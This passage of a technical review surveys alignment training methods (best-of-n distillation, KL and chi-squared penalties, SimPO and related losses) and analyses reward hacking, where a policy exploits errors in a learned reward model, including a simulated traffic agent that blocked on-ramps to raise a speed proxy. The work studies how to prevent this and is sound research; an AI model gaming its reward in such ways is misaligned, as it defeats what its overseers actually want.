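Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response of each n. Under the best-of-n policy, the log density ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.2 nats at n = 8. BoNBoN uses this number as the target in the squared loss of identity preference optimization, which removes the need to choose β. It adds the imitation loss because the squared loss alone led to likelihood displacement. The lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

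The best-of-n policy has the correct average gap but does not minimise the squared loss, although Gui and colleagues say that both losses aim at it. At n = 2 the squared loss is ordinary identity preference optimization with β = ½. Its solution is proportional to π_ref exp(2F) and beats the reference policy 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for best-of-2. For larger n, reversing the ranking and the sign of every log ratio leaves the loss unchanged, so its minimiser must treat the top and bottom of the ranking as mirror images. Best-of-n does not. Relative to the reference policy, best-of-8 favours the 90th percentile 61 times as much as the median, but the median 78,000 times as much as the 10th percentile. The imitation term has to correct for this mismatch.

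The experiments used Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and Reddit summaries, with n = 8. BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85 per cent on dialogue, against a theoretical 88.9 for best-of-8. Models trained with DPO or identity preference optimization could match BoNBoN's win rate, but only with much more drift, and in some cases their responses were nearly twice as long. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments tested how well a model can copy best-of-n but did not test what happens when the reward model is wrong.

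### Using the rank as a reward

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise KL(π || π_n), where π is the model being trained. They show that this amounts to maximising a quantity that is never smaller than

(n − 1) E[log F(y)] − KL(π || π_ref).

Reinforcement learning can optimise this objective, with log F replacing the usual reward. Before training, the method estimates F once for each prompt by drawing M responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and calculating the share that score below y. Since n is only a number in the formula, raising it needs no extra samples.

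They compared these estimates with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 prompts and found no significant difference for any prompt at M = 250. However, with so few samples, the test can detect only differences of about 0.1 in F. At n = 100, best-of-n raises F to the power 99, so a much smaller error would change the target a great deal. In a separate test at n = 10, 32 samples were enough for competitive results and took ten minutes on one GPU.

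Their first task was to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews. For each method, they trained models at several strengths and counted those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model was better on both measures. Best-of-n itself did best, but they left it out of this count.

| Method | Share of frontier, win rate against KL | Share of frontier, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
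| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares count points and do not show how far apart the methods were. The summarisation test is more informative because a separate, larger reward model judged the results. With Pythia-2.8B and n = 100, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but equalled it at 0.75 and 1. As with DPO's win rates at temperature 0, the advantage appeared at temperatures where the derivation does not apply.

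### Repeating best-of-2

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its loss is a weighted average of KL(π_n || π), which trains the model to imitate the winners, and KL(π || π_n), which uses log F as a reward. The imitation term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few answers, and the reward term keeps it from spreading over mediocre ones. On news summaries with a T5 model and n = 8, the combined loss reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone mainly reduced that one.

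BOND also avoids fixing n in advance. The best-of-2 of a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4 of the original, so ten rounds of perfect copying would give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, trains the model to imitate the best-of-2 of an "anchor" policy, which is updated to follow the model during training. For each prompt, J-BOND samples one response from the model and two from the anchor. The model's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. For a median response, the average reward equals log F, where F is the fraction of the anchor's responses that score lower. But the average reward barely distinguishes good responses from excellent ones: at F = 0.9 it is −0.03, while log F is −0.11, and both are 0 at F = 1.

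On Gemma 7B, J-BOND gave more reward at each level of divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, at four settings of β from 0.001 to 1. Google also used J-BOND to train released models, including Gemma 1.1 and the 9-billion-parameter RecurrentGemma. Sessa and colleagues note that Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B on safety and instruction following, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

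A fixed n gives the target a known cap and a bounded divergence. A moving anchor removes this safeguard because the cap doubles with each round, so the developer effectively chooses n by deciding when to stop.

### When the ranking is wrong

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward is harder to exploit because it depends only on ranks. This is correct for a single huge error. In the previous section, a harmful response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 draws dominated the KL optimum because of one mistaken score. Best-of-16 gives that response 0.16 per cent of the time, however large the mistake. Using only ranks also discards correct information, because a response that is far better gains no more than if it were slightly better.

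The protection weakens as n grows. Best-of-1,000 gives the harmful response 9.5 per cent of the time, and best-of-10,000 gives it 63 per cent. More common errors lower quality at much smaller n. Suppose a response's true value equals F, except that the top 5 per cent of the ranking consists of worthless responses that the reward model overrates. The average true value is 0.45 for the reference policy, 0.62 at n = 4, 0.39 at n = 16 and 0.04 at n = 64. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 averages 0.19, worse than best-of-16, because four fifths of its answers come from the overrated group.

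Khalaf and colleagues claim that this shape is general: as n increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true reward were F − F^10 + 0.6F^100, the average would rise from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.54 at n = 4, fall to 0.35 at n = 50 and rise again to 0.55 at n = 1,000. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak if the reward model's errors become steadily more common as its scores increase.

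### Choosing n

If there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, can search for it using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It therefore depends on some trustworthy scores, which are expensive to collect, and on the sample's prompts resembling those the model will receive.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the damage without knowing the true scores. Let ε be the chance that the reward model misorders two random draws from the reference policy, with ties counting half. Because no response becomes more than n times as likely, the error on the winners is at most about nε. They compare best-of-n with any other policy and show that its shortfall in true win rate is at most, up to a constant,

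nε log(1/ε) + (a term for what n draws are too few to find).

The second term shrinks as n grows, so n should be large enough to find good responses but small enough to keep the first term low. With the best n, no method that only samples and scores responses can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. But at ε = 0.01 and n = 16, the first term is already 0.74, and the most a win rate can fall is 1. The guarantee is useful at that n only if the reward model misorders no more than about one pair in a thousand.

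They also propose a variant whose error does not grow with the number of samples, N. It uses the samples to approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they derive from a penalty on density ratios above M. M limits the exploitation, and a larger N only makes the selection more precise. The variant eliminates the decline as N grows, but an error of up to about Mε remains and someone still has to choose M, so the abstract's claim that it "provably eliminates reward-hacking" is too strong.

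Another option is to pick among the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this method. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision. No single degree of randomness was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

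A fixed n also doesn't account for differences between prompts. On a hard prompt most candidates are bad, so each extra draw is another chance for a bad answer to get a high score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws small batches and stops when a response clears a threshold, adjusting the threshold to control the risk of accepting a bad answer.

### Distilling a moving target

One round of distillation can at most match best-of-n sampling from the starting model. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) aims to remove this limit with BLADE, a method for training language models that recommend products or media. BLADE re-estimates the best-of-n distribution as the model improves. This has the same drawback as BOND's moving anchor, because a fixed target limits how far the model can drift as well as how much it can improve.

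*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to distillation in which the model still draws n samples for each answer and is trained for that use. The loss applies to the response that best-of-n returns, so the model needs only one good response among the n, and its attempts can vary. This suits a developer who already plans to draw several samples per answer, but it doesn't reduce the computation per answer as distillation was meant to.

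## Chi-squared penalties against reward hacking

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as under the base policy, and a quantilizer has a similar cap. The KL penalty has no such cap, but developers still rely on it to keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately.

### True reward against divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

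The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then checked its predictions on a run with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

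Most of the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty. When they added one at several strengths, the policy's proxy score at a given divergence rose, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. This agrees with the exact solution, which has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence and does not depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also somewhat restrained the runs without a penalty.

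*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can usefully diverge given its data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

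Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, KL divergence limits a policy's gain in expected true reward to σ√(2KL). Applying the same argument to the reward model's errors requires them to behave like normal variables too.

### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Suppose the reference policy gives some bad response once in 100 million draws, and the reward model overstates its score by 1,000. A policy that gives this response 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points of proxy reward, all of it from the reward model's error. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.13, so at β = 1 the KL-regularized objective rises by almost 10.

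The policy has made the response a million times as likely, but the KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio, 13.8. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1 under the reference policy, which equals the average ratio under the trained policy minus 1. Here it is about 10,000. If the response were 100 times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence would rise to 0.17 and the chi-squared divergence to a million.

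*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. The proof constructs a policy that gives rewards above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average.

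The table shows this construction with c = 10 for two invented reward distributions. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the exponential one.

| Threshold t | Probability above t after the shift | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
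| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

With an exponential tail, the extra 10 points always add about 10 nats of KL divergence, but with the heavy tail they add almost none, provided the policy picks a rare enough response. The KL-regularized objective then has no maximum at any β, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If both parts are light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the utility without limit.

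A similar division appears when a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to the reference level. A bounded or light-tailed reward avoids the catastrophic case.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

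Sampling cannot find a response that occurs once in 100 million draws, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequences scored only a couple of points above average and were extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced the top sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. For these models, the team did not find the kind of exploit the theorem describes, with high reward at low divergence.

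This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the team examined two fairly small models and the search might have missed better exploits. A light-tailed total score also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

Light tails also don't explain why the gold scores fall. Gao and colleagues had shown that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy score. Their measured gold scores fell, so at least one of those conditions must be wrong. If the tails are light, the more likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward, with errors concentrated on responses that are bad in ways the reward model misses. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence probably fails in practice.

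### Bounding the error with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

The chi-squared divergence gives a bound that needs neither light tails nor independence. Write e(y) for the error (proxy reward minus true reward), t(y) for the density ratio, and ē for the average error under the reference policy. When the policy moves from π_ref to π, the average error grows by

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(t − 1)(e − ē)].

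Subtracting ē makes no difference, because t − 1 averages to zero under the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, so

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ_e √χ²,

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. In the example, σ_e is 0.1 and √χ² is 100. The bound is 10 points, which is exactly how much the error grew.

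If a developer subtracts βχ² instead of β times the KL divergence, the best policy for a single response is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2β)),

where r̄ is the average proxy reward under the reference policy. If the bracket is negative for some response, that response gets zero probability and the constant shifts so that the rest add up to one. The density ratio now grows in proportion to the reward, where the KL optimum has an exponential. At β = 1, the bad response becomes 501 times as likely, or about five in a million. The KL optimum at β = 1 gives it practically every time. A quantilizer is stricter still, since its cap does not depend on the reward at all.

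The formula also implies that, as long as no response has reached zero probability, the average true reward changes by the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy, divided by 2β. Any positive correlation therefore guarantees an improvement. The table uses the earlier three-response example, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. Its last two columns give the average true reward when the proxy overrates one response whose true reward is −1.

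| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | C is really worth −1 | B is really worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Chi-squared optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared optimum, β = 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared optimum, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.63 | −0.25 | 0.88 |

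When C is overrated, the covariance happens to be zero, so the true reward stays at 0.20 as β decreases, until A's probability reaches zero at β = 0.25. Below that, the formula no longer applies and the true reward falls. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has already lost most of the reference policy's true reward at β = 1.

### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of bound to define reward hacking. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the example, overrating C makes the correlation zero, so that reward would not count as a proxy.

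The definition leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of 1. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the remainder can contribute at most √χ² on average, so

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²).

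The true reward is guaranteed to increase if the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, exceeds 0.44√χ² at a correlation of ρ = 0.9, or 0.95√χ² at ρ = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus β√χ². In their theory, β is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. They caution that the theorem does not guarantee that any policy reaches this threshold.

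For an agent that acts over many steps, "Correlated Proxies" measures the divergence on the states and actions the agent visits, not just on its choices in each state. Its example is a policy that doses insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes. If the policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, their choices look almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt has no such drift, so comparing choices gives the same result as comparing visited states and actions.

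No formula gives how often a policy visits each state, so occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) trains a discriminator network to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the log of the density ratio between the two policies, and ORPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the density ratio from the training reward.

They tested the penalty in five settings, each with a flawed proxy. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

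| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on choices | 6.86 |
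| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on choices | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty caused a collapse, which every penalty prevented. In the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from penalising states as well as choices, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In the pandemic task, penalising states as well as choices raised the reward by 0.47 under KL, and switching to chi-squared raised it by another 0.56. In the gridworld, chi-squared raised the reward from 6.86 to 9.17, but it helped only when the penalty covered states as well as choices. For the language model, chi-squared gained 0.57 over the reference policy and KL gained 0.44, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of penalty weights than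 KL.

The results show each method at its best weight, which the team chose using the true reward. A developer could not do that in practice.

### A chi-squared version of direct preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, put the chi-squared penalty into the DPO loss. The substitution behind DPO needs every response to keep some probability, and a pure chi-squared penalty can fail this test, as it does for response A in the example at β = 0.25. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back. Their combined penalty averages

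f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t,

whose slope is t + log t. The implicit reward is β(t + log t), where DPO has β log t. The resulting loss, χPO, is otherwise the DPO loss, except that it also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

The added t barely matters for a response that has become rarer but dominates for one that has become much more common. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal density ratio is at most of the order of 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 10 and β = 1, these are 11 and about 22,000.

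Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe response 50 per cent of the time, two rare responses 5 per cent each, and a worthless one 40 per cent. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response 1, and the other 0. The data contain neither rare response, and the learned reward swaps their values. At β = 0.2, the DPO optimum for this wrong reward gives the bad rare response 53 per cent of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.30 to 0.22. The χPO optimum gives it 15 per cent of the time, and the average true reward is about 0.36. A larger β would improve DPO here, to about 0.34 at β = 0.5, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works well.

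With enough comparisons, χPO provably performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The number of comparisons needed grows with that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The proof requires that the comparisons come from the reference policy, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the optimum. As is common in results for this preference model, the bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, so it is very large when the rewards span more than a few points. If preferences can form cycles, no algorithm can have the same guarantee.

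The team trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows the average win rate over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
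| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared term mainly helps when the developer has trained for too long or set β too low. Part of the gap in those cases arises because χPO holds the policy closer to the reference at the same β. A fairer test would compare the methods with each at its own best setting.

The chi-squared term does little against likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, the displaced policy cuts the probability of the chosen response from 0.4 to 0.04 and that of the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.0001. Its χPO loss at β = 1 without clipping is 0.01, lower than the 0.04 of the policy a developer would want. The chi-squared term reacts to responses that have become more common, but here both have become rarer.

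### When the comparisons come from another model

Many developers train on public comparisons of other models' responses, which breaks an assumption of the χPO proof. A bad response may appear in only one comparison and win it by chance; a response that is a full point worse wins 27 per cent of the time. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct cases with three possible responses in which DPO and identity preference optimization have a probability of about 10 per cent or more of falling at least 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. χPO fails in the same way when β is at most 1/3. The divergence from the reference policy can be small in these cases because it does not measure how much data supports each preference.

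To counter reward hacking, POWER trains against the least favourable reward consistent with the data and gives more weight to responses that the data cover well. A second component, dynamic labels, weakens the training signal from comparisons that look untrustworthy. The combination beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst-case idea to Laidlaw's definition. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and solve for the one that would hurt the current policy most. With both rewards again in standard deviations, the policy's gain against this worst case is

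ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This is the exact minimum, so it is at least as high as the earlier bound. The last term no longer penalizes the policy for divergence that follows the proxy. In five simulated settings, including one with a language model, the method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and competitive true rewards.

### Costs and weak points

The chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate than the KL divergence because the largest density ratios dominate the average. For example, if the log density ratio is normally distributed over the policy's responses, a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of about 485 million. The responses that account for most of it occur about four times in a million draws, so a training batch is unlikely to contain any.

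ORPO's discriminator has a related problem. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained it too little, so policies still visited states the reference policy never reaches. Training it longer reduced these visits. Their error bound for the estimated ratio is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

When the chi-squared divergence is 485 million, √χ² is about 22,000, so the guarantee allows the average error to grow by 22,000 standard deviations. Best-of-60,000 also has a KL divergence of 10 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 30,000, which allows growth of 173 standard deviations. Both bounds are too weak to be useful, so the case for the penalty rests on how trained models behave.

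A developer also needs to know ρ or σ_e, and cannot measure either in the case that matters most, when large errors are rare. If a response with an error of 1,000 turns up once in 100 million draws, someone who checked a million samples would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it and so setting the penalty too low. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the tails are so heavy that the error has infinite variance, the bound gives no guarantee.

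As with a quantilizer, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy. At best, it ensures that the trained policy is no worse on average than the reference policy, which may already be unacceptable.

### KL is still the usual choice

Recent papers still describe the KL penalty as the standard defence against reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls a per-token KL penalty widely adopted, and proposes instead measuring drift in a representation learned by the reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues say that most earlier methods against reward hacking limit the policy with a KL penalty. They found that periodically resetting the reference policy, which lets the model drift further from its start, led to regions where the reward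 model was more accurate. Distance from the original model is therefore an imperfect guide to where the reward model fails, whichever divergence one uses.

The experiments so far are not strong evidence for switching large training runs to chi-squared penalties. Huang's team used a one-billion-parameter model and called their tests preliminary, and four of Laidlaw's five settings were simulators. For single responses from a language model, the chi-squared penalty's measured advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty was small.

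## Training recipes that drop the derived terms

If a derivation explains why a method works, removing a term that the derivation requires should make the method worse. Developers have often removed such terms, including the reference policy in direct preference optimization (DPO) and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, though usually to save computation rather than to test the theory. When the removal does no harm, the result is inconclusive, because a small learning rate or a short training run can limit drift much as the missing term would.

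### A preference loss without a reference policy

DPO scores a response by β times the log of its density ratio. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, leave out the reference policy and use the response's average log probability per token, multiplied by β. Their loss for a recorded pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin that the developer sets.

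"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" argues that DPO trains on a score that compares the model's probabilities with the reference policy's, while the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In the paper's DPO model, the rejected response still had the higher average probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly. The KL-regularized objective allows this, because its optimum can still favour a rejected response that the reference policy gave far more often than the preferred one.

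Dropping only π_ref leaves most of the algebra unchanged. It is equivalent to using a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. The KL penalty then rewards entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the optimal policy for this objective, which is proportional to exp(r/β). Z(x) cancels between two responses, as in DPO.

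Without the reference policy, A, B and C in the three-response example get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at β = 1, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The change is much larger for real text, because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. There are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens, so at β = 1 a single good answer would need a reward about 216 points higher than the gibberish to be as likely as all of it combined. Preference data almost never include gibberish, so the loss can't train a model to avoid it. SimPO still produces good models because training starts from a fine-tuned model and doesn't move far from it.

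The other two changes break the derivation. Dividing β by a response's length also divides the β log Z(x) term, which then no longer cancels when the two responses differ in length. The margin breaks the Bradley-Terry model. With γ = 0.5, two responses with equal scores each have a 38 per cent chance of winning, so the probabilities sum to 76 per cent instead of 100. If 73 per cent of annotators prefer one response, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.28, whereas Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 1. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that neither change follows from their derivation.

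### What happened when the reference policy went

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a model on public chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses per prompt from it, and used a ranking model to pick the best and worst. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. RRHF is an earlier loss that also uses the average log probability.

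| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| Identity preference optimization | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but it differs from DPO in three ways. Without length normalisation, its win rates on the Mistral models fell to 11.9 and 19.1 per cent, well below DPO's. So removing the reference policy lowered the win rates, and length normalisation more than made up for the loss.

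A long response has a low total log probability under both the trained model and the reference policy because it has more tokens, so DPO's ratio of the two probabilities partly corrects for length. Without any correction for length, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text.

SimPO also cut training time by about 20 per cent and memory use by about 10 per cent, compared with a DPO implementation that ran the reference model alongside the policy.

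### What limits drift instead

The KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small under SimPO, although nothing in the loss limits it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They warn that a model could still, in principle, reach a low loss while its text degenerates. *Explicit Preference Optimization* goes further and says that developers can never train SimPO to convergence.

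The margin γ may also substitute for the reference policy. In the DPO loss, β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) is a fixed number for each pair and takes the same place as γ. Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference model's log ratio stayed in a narrow range during DPO training, and suggest that with recorded data the reference policy mainly supplies a margin. But they plotted batch averages, which can hide large differences between pairs.

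Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO, unrelated to Laidlaw's method of the same abbreviation) adds a supervised imitation term instead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this term as ORPO's regularizer and the margin as SimPO's. These regularizers aren't always enough. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 6.33 before preference training. Five methods, including SimPO, left the average between 6.23 and 6.62, but ORPO cut it to 2.12. On another model of the same size, ORPO and DPO had the same score.

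ORPO also did poorly on the safety tests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025). On a harmlessness measure where lower is better, it scored between 0.40 and 0.50 on two sets of unfamiliar prompts, while DPO scored between 0.02 and 0.14 and PPO below 0.19. ORPO's lack of a reference policy can't be the whole explanation, because KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, uses one and still scored between 0.29 and 0.37.

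### Many losses under the same tuning

New losses usually look better than DPO in the papers that introduce them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses using the same data and starting model. They searched the same kind of grid for each loss, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. They also improved ORPO by moving its imitation term into a separate fine-tuning stage.

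Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The other four are pointwise and push the chosen score up and the rejected score down independently. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Reddit summaries for a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
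| Starting model | | 2.6% | 35.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| Identity preference optimization | pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
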